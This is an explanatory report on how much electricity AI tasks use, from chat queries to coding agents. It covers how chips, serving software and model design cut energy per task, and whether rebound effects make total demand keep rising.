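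### How much energy a task takes today

Several estimates of the energy used by a short chat are similar. Google puts the median text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.24 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. A Microsoft Research study in the journal *Joule* found a median of 0.31 Wh, rising to 3.91 Wh for long reasoning answers, according to a summary by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Altman's figure is the hardest to use because his statement left out much of the information needed to interpret it, as Mytton notes in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*.

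Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh per query is about a tenth of an older figure that many people still quote. The older calculation assumed answers of about 1,500 words on an earlier Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed shorter answers, the newer H100 and servers running at 70% of peak power, as PC Gamer reported. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better models and hardware, and to the higher token count in the older calculation. It also calls its own figure relatively pessimistic, so many queries probably use less.

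Fewer estimates exist for heavier tasks, and the estimates don't all cover the same equipment. One estimate in the table, described below, comes from a climate scientist's own use of a coding agent.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ChatGPT query | 0.3 | Epoch AI | Servers answering the query, without training |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot | 0.6 | Ostrovsky | Answering, plus a share of developing the model |
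| Input of 7,500 words | 2.5 | Epoch AI, cited by Our World in Data | Answering only |
| Input of 75,000 words | 40 | Epoch AI, cited by Our World in Data | Answering only |
| Agent request | 1.1 | IEA, cited by Our World in Data | AI chips only |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 | IEA, cited by Our World in Data | AI chips only |
| Prompt to a coding agent, one heavy user | 150 (60 to 290) | Hausfather | All data centre electricity |

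The IEA's figures for agents look low beside the others because they count only the electricity used by the chips, not the rest of the data centre. Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, roughly doubles such figures to get the total, which raises a large text query from 0.3 Wh to as much as 0.6 Wh. Epoch AI finds that AI chips use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, which implies multiplying the chip figure by 2.5. On that basis, the IEA's agent request with reasoning uses a total of 100 to 125 Wh. This is within the range for the heavy user's prompts, although the two estimates use different methods.

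The gap between 1.1 and 50 Wh comes from reasoning. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and each word uses electricity whether or not the user sees it. An agent that reasons does this every time it calls the model. Ritchie notes that the IEA's example agent makes only four to six calls per request. A long programming job can involve many more.

### Why agents use so much more

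The best public record of an agent's consumption comes from a single user. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which records every token. His 1,138 prompts led to about 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times as much as a chat message.

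Rereading accounted for 96% of those tokens, and the agent's output for only about 0.4%. A language model has no memory between calls, so at every step an agent has to give the model the whole record of the job so far: the instructions, the files opened, the commands run and their results. This record, called the context, gets longer with each step.

The total therefore grows much faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to the context. The model processes 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and so on, so that after *n* steps it has processed

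5,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

The total comes to 390,000 tokens after 12 steps and about 25 million after 100, although the context then holds only 500,000. Ten times as many steps lead to about a hundred times as many tokens. Real agents limit this growth by summarising old material or restarting with a shorter context, and it is also limited by how much text a model can take in at once.

Rereading a token takes less energy than reading it for the first time, because the data centre stores the results of earlier calculations in a cache instead of repeating them. AI companies charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, and Hausfather assumes that the energy falls in the same proportion. On that assumption, the cached tokens, which were 96% of the total, still used more than twice as much energy as the new input, which was 3.6%. Without the cache, the agent would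 use several times more electricity.

The conversion from tokens to electricity is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't publish its energy use per token. Hausfather applied three published methods, which gave between 70 and 330 kWh. He is also an unusually heavy user, often running several agents at once. Another estimate he cites is 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session, compared with about 600 Wh for his own.

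Even so, a minority of users this heavy could use a lot of electricity. Hausfather's use of agents takes about 1.1 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. If 140 million people used agents as heavily, they would use as much electricity as all AI-focused data centres did in 2025. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, so 140 million is about one in seven of them.

### A working day of AI labour

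Current users are a poor guide if AI eventually does a large share of the world's work. Another approach is to start with the work and ask how much electricity it would take:

workers replaced or added × working days × tokens per working day × electricity per token.

The number of tokens AI needs to do a day of human work is very uncertain. Agents that build financial models, charts and dashboards appear to use roughly 7 to 30 million tokens on work that would take an analyst eight hours. Simple jobs that divide into short tasks might need a million or fewer, while work that depends on a lot of background knowledge, judgement and checking might need 100 million.

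There are two ways to estimate the electricity. Hausfather's records imply about 0.05 kWh per million tokens. The other way is to work backwards from price. Suppose customers pay $1 per million tokens, 60% of that covers the cost of running the model, electricity is 12% of that cost, and a kilowatt-hour costs 6 cents. Then

$1 × 0.60 × 0.12 ÷ $0.06 = 1.2 kWh per million tokens,

which is more than 20 times as much. The table applies both figures to one AI worker and to a billion of them, each doing 250 working days a year.

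| Tokens per working day | One worker, per day (records) | One worker, per day (price) | A billion workers, per year (records) | A billion workers, per year (price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.05 kWh | 1.2 kWh | 13 TWh | 300 TWh |
| 10 million | 0.5 kWh | 12 kWh | 130 TWh | 3,000 TWh |
| 100 million | 5 kWh | 120 kWh | 1,300 TWh | 30,000 TWh |

A billion AI workers would use less than a tenth of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 in the lowest case, and almost as much as the whole world generates in the highest. The middle row gives an average load of 15 GW or 340 GW, depending on the estimate of electricity per token. The data centres would need somewhat more capacity than their average load.

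The two estimates of electricity per token can't both be right for the same work. At $1 per million tokens, Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens would have cost about $3,200, but 170 kWh at 6 cents per kWh costs about $10. Electricity would be 0.3% of the price, while the other estimate is based on 7%. Either his energy figure is too low, or chips, other costs and profit make up more of the price than that estimate allows.

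As a rough check, a short chat exchange uses about a thousand tokens and 0.3 Wh, or 0.3 kWh per million tokens. An agent's tokens should take less energy on average on the same model, because nearly all of them come from the cache. This makes 1.2 kWh look too high, although agents often run on larger models than free chatbots do. The true figure is probably closer to the one from the records, but no one outside the AI companies can confirm it.

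Tokens per working day is the most important assumption. It varies by a factor of 100 in the table, compared with just over 20 for electricity per token, and there is less reason to expect it to stabilize. Agents have so far mainly done the work that is easiest to hand over, such as programming and data analysis, and other work may take more tokens. Longer jobs can also use disproportionately more tokens, because agents reread their earlier context as they work. An agent that works for eight hours in one continuous context processes about eight times as many tokens as it would in eight separate one-hour jobs, unless it shortens the context along the way.

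Failed attempts also use tokens. If an employer accepts only half of an agent's work and the agent redoes the rest until it passes, each accepted day of work takes twice as many tokens.

The human working day may also be a poor unit for AI work, because a company can copy an AI system thousands of times, run it through the night, or split a job among small specialised models. But with any other unit, we would still need to know how many tokens a useful piece of work takes. Using the estimate from Hausfather's records, a billion AI workers would need about a quarter of the electricity that all data centres used in 2025 if each worker used 10 million tokens a day, and almost three times as much as those data centres if each used 100 million.

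## How much less energy each AI task needs

Electricity use per token is falling fast, though the estimates for AI workers assume it will stay at today's level. Chips, cooling, software and models are all improving, and their gains multiply. If a new chip halves the electricity per calculation and a better model halves the calculations per answer, each answer takes a quarter of the electricity.

A formula from Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, helps to show where each gain enters. In simplified form it is

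energy per answer = server power × overhead × tokens per answer ÷ tokens per second.

A Microsoft study found that a short chat answer uses a median of 0.31 Wh. The study's standard server has eight H100 chips and draws about 7.1 kilowatts in steady use, and cooling and other overhead add perhaps 20%. At that power, a 300-token answer uses 0.31 Wh if the server generates about 2,300 tokens a second across all users. If better software doubles that speed without increasing power use, the energy per answer halves.

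### Chips, number formats and cooling

The IEA (2026) estimates that the computing leading AI chips do per watt has grown by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, though the gains are uneven and gradually slowing. They come from smaller transistors, which need less charge to switch, from memory placed closer to the processor, and from circuits designed mainly for the arithmetic AI needs. Google reports that its data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, which works out at about 43% a year.

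Claims about individual chips can suggest much larger gains than this. In one benchmark, Nvidia's B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second as the H100. But the newer chip draws more power, and the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the gain in calculation per watt at 47–82%, according to Oviedo and colleagues. New chips also save electricity only once they are installed, and the average data centre is years behind the best hardware.

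Some of the gain comes from using shorter numbers. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, which developers used to store and multiply in a 16-bit format. An 8-bit format halves the data to move and needs much simpler circuits. On the H100, switching from 16 to 8 bits yields 1.4 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second. Newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which might add another factor of 1.5 to 3 if the model's answers don't get worse. EPRI's higher figure for chip progress already includes the switch to 8 bits, so multiplying it by a separate gain for precision would count the same saving twice.

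Better cooling offers smaller savings. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The IEA gives values of 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run sites and 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large ones. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts a site's total electricity use by a quarter. Google's average is already 1.09, so even perfect cooling and power supply would save it only about 8%. Retrofitting old buildings is difficult and expensive, so much of the possible saving will come only when operators replace them.

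Epoch AI's finding that AI chips use only about 40% of an AI data centre's power is compatible with a PUE of 1.1. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking, which PUE doesn't treat as overhead.

### Serving many people at once

The software that runs a finished model can save far more energy than better cooling can, mainly because moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives illustrative figures of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules to fetch one bit from memory. At these rates, fetching a 16-bit weight takes about 80 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition that use it take about 0.3.

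A server that answers one person at a time uses 80 picojoules to fetch each weight for every token. If it processes 100 answers together, which is called batching, it can fetch each weight once for all of them, cutting that energy to 0.8 picojoules per token. Larger batches save more energy but make each user wait longer, so companies can't increase batch size without limit.

Tests without batching greatly overstate the energy AI services use per prompt. AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that runs one prompt at a time, measured 1.72 Wh per prompt for Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta. Another measurement of the same model, under conditions closer to a real service, found 0.08 Wh. The prompts weren't identical and the software differed in more than batching, but the gap is more than twentyfold, so the energy per prompt depends heavily on how a company runs its models.

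Other serving methods avoid repeated or badly matched work:

- Caching, which makes it cheaper for agents to reread their context, also saves a model from processing the whole text again for each new token.
- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. Reported speed gains are 2 to 3 times.
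- Reading a prompt is heavy on arithmetic, while writing an answer is heavy on memory. Giving the two jobs to separate groups of chips has raised output by 1.4 to 2.3 times.

### Making the model smaller

The largest savings come from changing the model so that it needs fewer calculations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion, less than a tenth, for each token. The computer still has to hold all 235 billion in memory.

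Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers. Oviedo and colleagues cite energy savings of 5 to 10 times. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into versions with 7 to 70 billion weights that performed about as well as models three to five times larger. Better training data and methods also save energy by letting a small model learn what once required a large one.

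A company can also keep its large model but use it less, with a router, a program that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues report in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that routing each question to the smallest capable model, often one on the user's laptop, used 64% less energy than sending every question to a data centre. They tested single questions and answers, which suit small models better than long agentic jobs do.

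Oviedo and colleagues combined published results like these into a forecast for the next generation of chips and models.

| Layer improved | Expected gain | Median energy per short answer, if only this layer improves |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.31 Wh |
| Chips and cooling | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |
| Serving software | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Model | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh |

Using moderate values for each layer, the study estimates a combined gain of 8 to 20 times. Multiplying the upper ends of the ranges would give 125 times, but the study rejects that figure because the methods overlap and interfere with each other. For instance, adding a router saves less energy if the model has already been shrunk.

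### Google's measurement of Gemini

Most of those results come from tests of one method at a time, but *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) covers a whole working service, Google's Gemini apps. The Google team recorded the electricity used by the machines that served the apps, including those running small supporting models that sort and rank requests, and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh.

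| Component | Wh per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods or failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The figure leaves out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres, but it still covers more than most such figures. The team got 0.10 Wh when it counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. That narrower figure is not comparable with another company's full total.

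Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google credits better models with a factor of 23 and busier machines with a factor of 1.4. Together these account for a 32-fold drop, leaving almost none of the drop to be explained by new chips or cooling. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that answer quality rose over the same period.

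A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that Google started at about 7.9 Wh per query in May 2024, which is surprisingly high. The 0.3 Wh estimate for a ChatGPT query assumed GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that same month. If both figures are roughly right, Google began the year far behind its main competitor in efficiency and spent it catching up, so the 33-fold fall would be a poor guide to the industry's usual pace.

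### What a median prompt leaves out

Google's method of finding the median makes the fall harder to interpret. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts. Suppose that 55% of prompts go to a model that uses 4 Wh and 45% to one that uses 0.2 Wh. The median is 4 Wh. If the shares swap, the median drops twentyfold to 0.2 Wh, although neither model has improved and the mean has fallen by only 17%. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google doesn't explain exactly which models it measured, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from prompts moving between models. Moving people to a smaller model saves electricity, but the mean energy per prompt may have fallen by much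 less than 33-fold.

Google chose the median because a few very heavy prompts would distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but heavy prompts matter most for electricity demand, since total use is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean. Google's paper doesn't report the mean or the number of prompts.

The mean energy per answer can be much higher than the median. In the Microsoft team's simulation, a billion short chat answers use 0.73 GWh, or a mean of 0.73 Wh each. Excluding an allowance for idle machines and networks, the mean is about 0.56 Wh, still nearly twice the median. If one answer in ten is a long reasoning answer, the mean more than doubles to 1.7 Wh, but the median answer is still a short one.

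Journalists made broader objections. The Decoder accused Google of drawing attention to one low-impact query when the real impact comes from billions of them. ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* objected that the research leaves out training and the wider infrastructure. Both are right about these omissions, but neither objection shows that 0.24 Wh is the wrong figure for answering a text prompt.

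A second year of data would help more, because it would show whether energy per task has kept falling. Google's latest environmental report still gives only the 33-fold fall over twelve months, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*.

### How a tenfold fall fits with slower progress in chips

The IEA estimates that the energy needed per task falls at least tenfold a year, while the number of calculations chips can do per watt-hour improves by 30–40%. Energy per task can fall faster than chips improve because a smaller model can finish the same task with fewer calculations.

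The IEA's chapter on efficiency doesn't show how it arrived at tenfold. It does cite research which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance has halved roughly every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year. Adding a factor of 2.5 for serving software, a fairly optimistic value from the Microsoft study, gives

1.4 (chips) × 2.8 (models) × 2.5 (serving) ≈ 10.

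So the energy needed per task could fall tenfold in a year, but only if every layer improves a lot in that year. The serving gain projected in the Microsoft study is for a whole generation of hardware or models, which may take longer than a year.

The factor of 2.8 may also be too high, because the research measured the compute needed for training. Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from, while the compute per token written depends mainly on size. If developers shrink both equally, a 2.8-fold saving in training makes the model only √2.8, or about 1.7, times smaller. The product then falls from 10 to about 6. Developers can save more per token by training a small model for much longer than usual, or by distillation, both of which use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run the model.

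Dunnmon and colleagues found that the useful output per watt of small models that run on laptops and similar devices rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The total is about 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.4 from multiplying 1.4 by 1.7, though the match may be partly coincidence because the measures differ. A model on a laptop serves one person and gains nothing from batching, so it's a fair test of progress in chips and models alone. That progress was much slower than tenfold a year.

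Small differences between these rates become enormous if they last.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain if it lasted five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| Small models and their chips | 2.3 times | 65 times |
| Chips and training methods | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| IEA, energy per task | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Google, median prompt | 33 times | 39 million times |

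The last two rows aren't plausible forecasts. A billion short answers a day use about 0.27 TWh a year at the Microsoft team's mean of 0.73 Wh each. After a 100,000-fold improvement, they would use about 2.7 MWh a year, only about 2.5 times what Hausfather's coding agents use now. The recent pace probably comes from companies fixing obvious waste in a new technology, and they can fix most of it only once.

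### The same task, or the best available answer

All these gains apply to tasks that stay the same. Developers also use better efficiency to offer more capable models, so the most advanced models can use more energy per task even as the energy needed for any fixed task falls.

Reasoning models can use more electricity per answer even if they use less per token. In the Microsoft study, the median length is 300 tokens for a short answer and 5,000 for a reasoning answer. If a new model needs a tenth of the electricity per token but writes 17 times as many tokens, each answer takes 1.7 times as much electricity as before. The user gets a better answer for that extra electricity, and could still get the old answer with a tenth of the electricity it used to take.

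By the study's estimates, long reasoning raises the median energy of an answer 13-fold, which roughly offsets the 8- to 20-fold efficiency gain expected from chips, serving and models combined. A company that moved all its users from short answers to reasoning would use up most or all of one generation's savings.

Oviedo and colleagues note that the newer generation of leading models had become smaller than the one before, because developers learned that they had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Reasoning, rather than model size, then pushed energy per answer up again. These changes make the energy that leading models use per task much harder to predict than the energy needed for a fixed task.

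### How much room is left

The best data centres have almost no overhead left to remove. Savings from lower precision will also run out soon, because once weights have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, they can be halved only twice more before each is a single bit. Better serving software can save somewhat more, especially at companies with less experience than Google. But idle machines account for only a tenth of the energy of Google's median prompt, so keeping them busy can't save more than that.

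Chips have much further to go, though progress is slow. Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They calculated the least energy that an operation could take as

energy = transistors switched × energy per switch + wires charged × wire length × capacitance per unit of length × voltage².

Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat, which sets a minimum energy per switch, and a reliable transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum. The wires matter at least as much. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt) and to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the wires' energy by a factor of 49. But at voltages that low, transistors become hard to switch reliably and waste more energy through leakage.

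Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a wide range and repeatedly drew random values from it. Their central estimate was that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, though anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising. Nvidia's next generation after the H100 is already 1.5 to 1.8 times as efficient.

If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain over the H100 would take about 16 years. At 30% a year, it would take about 20. Since the H100 came out in 2022, chips would reach this ceiling around 2040. If the true limit is only 40 times the H100's efficiency, they would reach it around 2033.

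Progress could slow well before then. In an industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues, the spacing between transistors shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Ho and colleagues' estimate mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out moving data to and from memory, which takes far more energy. Real systems will therefore fall short of the ceiling unless memory improves too.

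Some technologies could get around these limits. Ho and colleagues excluded chips that recover the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat, and chips that calculate inside the memory or send data as light. Optical links are the closest to wide use. The IEA reports that the first optical links between server racks are entering production and expects links between chips from around 2027 or 2028, though it can't yet say how much energy optical links will save across whole data centres. Stacking memory on top of the processor also shortens the distance data travels, but makes the chip harder to cool.

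Changes to the model itself could probably save the most energy, but the limit on these savings is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows how few calculations a good answer requires. For some mathematics, coding and agentic work, small specialised models already use a tenth to a hundredth of the energy of models with over 100 billion weights. Many of these savings are available now to anyone willing to use a smaller model, but the IEA finds that competition and users' expectations push companies towards more capable models than most tasks need.

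## Whether efficiency gains reduce total energy use

If each AI task needs a tenth as much electricity as before, total electricity use falls only if people ask for fewer than ten times as many tasks. When an efficiency gain leads to extra use, economists call that extra use a rebound, because it cancels part of the saving. If the rebound is large enough to raise total energy use, the gain has backfired. People who expect this to happen with AI often call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

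### The condition for backfire

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that a gain cuts the price of an AI service in the same proportion as it cuts the energy per task. Then

tasks = constant × price^(−ε)

total energy = tasks × energy per task = constant × (energy per task)^(1 − ε).

When energy per task falls, total energy use falls if ε is below 1, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises if ε is above 1.

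For example, suppose energy per task halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, people ask for 1.41 times as many tasks, and total energy falls by 29%. Without a rebound it would fall by 50%, so the rebound cancels about two-fifths of the saving. With an elasticity of 1.5, people ask for 2.83 times as many tasks, and total energy rises by 41%.

Nobody has reliably measured the elasticity ε for AI. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) takes a range of 0.2 to 0.7 from studies of internet services and similar digital markets. At 0.7, halving the energy per task would cut total energy use by 19%. But people already knew what they wanted from those services, while cheaper AI may make new uses affordable, so ε could well be higher for AI.

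AI companies also don't always pass on their savings through lower prices. Users of a free chatbot pay nothing before or after an efficiency gain, so the rebound comes from the company, which may raise the limit on free messages or switch users to a more capable model.

### Why algorithms cause more rebound than chips

A chip that does the same calculations with half the electricity halves only the electricity bill. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of an AI service, the price falls by 5%, and even customers who are very sensitive to price won't buy much more. An algorithm that halves the calculations per task halves both the electricity and the chip time, so if the whole price depends on compute, the price falls by half.

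If a small efficiency gain cuts energy per task by 1% and a share *s* of the price falls with it, the price drops by *s*% and use rises by about *s* × ε%. Total energy use therefore rises only if *s* × ε is greater than 1. With electricity at 10% of the cost, a chip that saves only electricity raises total energy use if ε is above 10. For the algorithm, which lowers the whole price, ε only has to be above 1.

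Real chips fall between these cases, because a new generation usually does more calculations per dollar as well as per watt. The table shows how total energy changes when energy per task halves. For real chips, it assumes a 30% price cut.

| Price elasticity | Chip that only saves electricity (price down 5%) | Chip that is also cheaper per calculation (price down 30%) | Better algorithm (price down 50%) |
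|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −49% | −40% | −29% |
| 1.0 | −47% | −29% | 0% |
| 1.5 | −46% | −15% | +41% |
| 2.0 | −45% | +2% | +100% |

Most of the recent fall in energy per task seems to have come from better models and serving software, which reduce the chip time per task. Efficiency gains of this kind are the most likely to increase total energy use.

### The coal industry's forecast of 1999

Forecasters have underestimated efficiency before. In a May 1999 Forbes article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued that the spread of PCs would require more coal (reprinted in full in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). They accepted that chips were getting more efficient but argued that demand for computing was growing much faster. They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all digital equipment 13%, and thought it reasonable to expect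 the digital share to reach half "within the next decade". Mills had done the underlying study for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal-industry association.

Later accounts report a later deadline for the forecast. Berkeley Lab (2001), a US government laboratory that studied the claim, gave it as two decades, and Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, gives it as 2020. The forecast was wrong by any of these dates. A presentation from NASEO (2026), an association of American state energy officials, compares it with an estimate that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. That estimate excludes PCs, phones and networks. Even including all of these and cryptocurrency mining, computing used only about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Koomey and Masanet in *Understanding AI Energy Use*.

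The forecast started from bad data. Huber and Mills assumed that a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Researchers and officials who wrote to Forbes put a PC and monitor at about 150 watts, and said that Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business PCs as there were. Koomey estimated in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (2000) that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture it. He also noted that growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year before 1995 to 2.1% afterwards, just as internet use took off.

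Huber and Mills expected digital equipment's share of electricity use to grow almost fourfold in ten years, from 13% to half. The same growth from Koomey's estimate of 3% would have led to about 12%, which was probably still too high but much more plausible than half. So the episode is better evidence of poor measurement than of whether efficiency gains outpace demand. Estimates of data centre electricity use still differ, but by much less than the factor of four between 3% and 13%.

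### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

The period from 2010 to 2018 is better evidence that efficiency can keep up with demand. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that data centres' electricity use hardly grew in those years, although they did far more computing. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, a summary by co-author Koomey (2020), puts the rise at 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. Over the same period, the number of compute instances rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer and can share a physical server.

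Electricity use grew by a factor of 1.06 between 2010 and 2018, while computing grew by a factor of 6.5. Electricity use per instance therefore fell by 84% (1.06 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.16), or about 20% a year.

Much of the efficiency gain came from sharing servers. Many servers had sat idle most of the time while still drawing power. By 2018 each server hosted five times as many computing instances as in 2010, so operators needed only 30% more servers to run 6.5 times as many instances. Servers also became more efficient, and the energy needed to store a terabyte of data fell almost tenfold.

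Savings on cooling and other overhead were smaller, but the plateau also depended on them. Data Center Knowledge reported that computing equipment alone used 92 TWh in 2010 and 130 TWh in 2018. Overhead, the rest of the total, therefore fell from 102 TWh to 75 TWh. If it had instead grown in proportion to the equipment's energy use, data centres would have used about 274 TWh in 2018, 41% more than in 2010.

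Operators achieved much of this by moving work out of small, badly run server rooms. These and other traditional data centres held 79% of compute instances in 2010, but by 2018 cloud data centres held 89%. An operator can make that move only once. Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* (2020) reports a warning from the study's researchers that existing technology could absorb one more doubling of computing demand, which might take only a few years. They expected energy use to rise sharply after that.

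In the United States, data centres' energy use had already begun to rise. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that they used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. It dates the rise to 2017, when the total number of servers began to grow and servers with graphics processors for AI became numerous enough to affect total energy use. An update from the same laboratory, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), lowers the recent figures slightly and gives 192 TWh for 2024. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

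Some of the old savings may still be available. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability during training but at only 20% during inference in 2030. Companies could therefore serve more users with the same machines, but this would save electricity only if they then bought fewer servers. In one of the scenarios, inference servers are busier and also draw more power when idle, and electricity use in 2030 rises to 782 TWh because the number of servers stays the same.

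The plateau doesn't prove that the rebound was small, because a rebound of 100% would also have kept electricity use flat. But efficiency probably didn't cause all of the growth in computing, since people were also moving their films, photographs and office software online for other reasons. If demand would have grown anyway, efficiency prevented a large increase in electricity use.

### AI in an energy-economy model

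Kim and colleagues tried to explore the same contest up to 2050. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates the energy system and how it interacts with the economy, land use and emissions. They ran it for the United States with the equation

*E*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × γ(*t*),

where *E* is AI's electricity use in year *t*, *S* is the amount of computing in FLOP, and γ is the electricity used per FLOP, including cooling and other overhead. The model works out *S* from incomes and prices, while the researchers choose how γ changes.

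In the baseline, efficiency (γ) never improves, and AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, or roughly 10% of US electricity. In the "Slow" scenario, chip performance rises by about 180% per decade (11% a year), and electricity use is somewhat lower than in the baseline. In the "Rapid" scenario, computing per unit of electricity doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 (about 34% a year). Electricity use falls so low that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat it only as a stress test.

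They also varied how strongly demand responds to prices and incomes, with γ fixed at its baseline value.

| Assumption varied | Values tested | Effect on AI electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity | 0.2 to 1.2 (baseline 0.7) | Within 5% of the baseline |
| Income elasticity, low | 1.6 (baseline 2.5) | 56% lower by mid-century |
| Income elasticity, high | 3.5 (baseline 2.5) | 146% higher by mid-century |

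Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%. The review copy of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* gives exact percentages for its effect on demand, which follow almost directly from the formula. If income grows about 2.5-fold over the period, raising the elasticity by 1 multiplies demand by 2.5, and lowering it by 0.9 multiplies demand by 0.44. The strong effect of income is therefore mostly an assumption of the model.

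The test of price elasticity didn't include any efficiency gains, so the small effect it found doesn't show that rebound is unimportant. Better chips or algorithms never made computing cheaper in the test, so customers had little to respond to. A proper test of rebound would combine falling γ with elasticities above and below 1.

A more serious problem is that demand in the model grows too slowly. Since γ is fixed in the baseline, computing grows at the same rate as electricity use, which rises from 420 to 830 TWh over twenty years, or only 3.5% a year. The "Rapid" scenario assumes only that AI chips keep improving at their recent pace. If that is enough to make AI's electricity use implausibly low, the model must be missing most of what now drives demand.

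AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If world income grew by about 3% that year, income growth alone could explain this only if the income elasticity of demand were about 14, even with no improvement in efficiency. Kim and colleagues cite evidence for elasticities of 1.6 to 2.0 in comparable services, although they also ran the model with values of 4, 8 and 10. Demand outgrows rapid efficiency gains only at very high elasticities, but it can outgrow slow gains at more moderate ones.

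The study's more useful finding is that the duration of efficiency gains matters as much as their speed. If rapid gains stop in 2035, growth in demand can still overtake them later. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all AI work as one sector and leaves out the limits of local grids, and that its elasticities may not hold outside the United States.

### What happened in 2025

The average AI task used much less energy in 2025, but AI's total electricity use still rose by half. This could be backfire, meaning that the efficiency gains themselves increased total energy use. But Koomey and Masanet argue that demand is outpacing efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, and that efficiency isn't the reason it is spreading.

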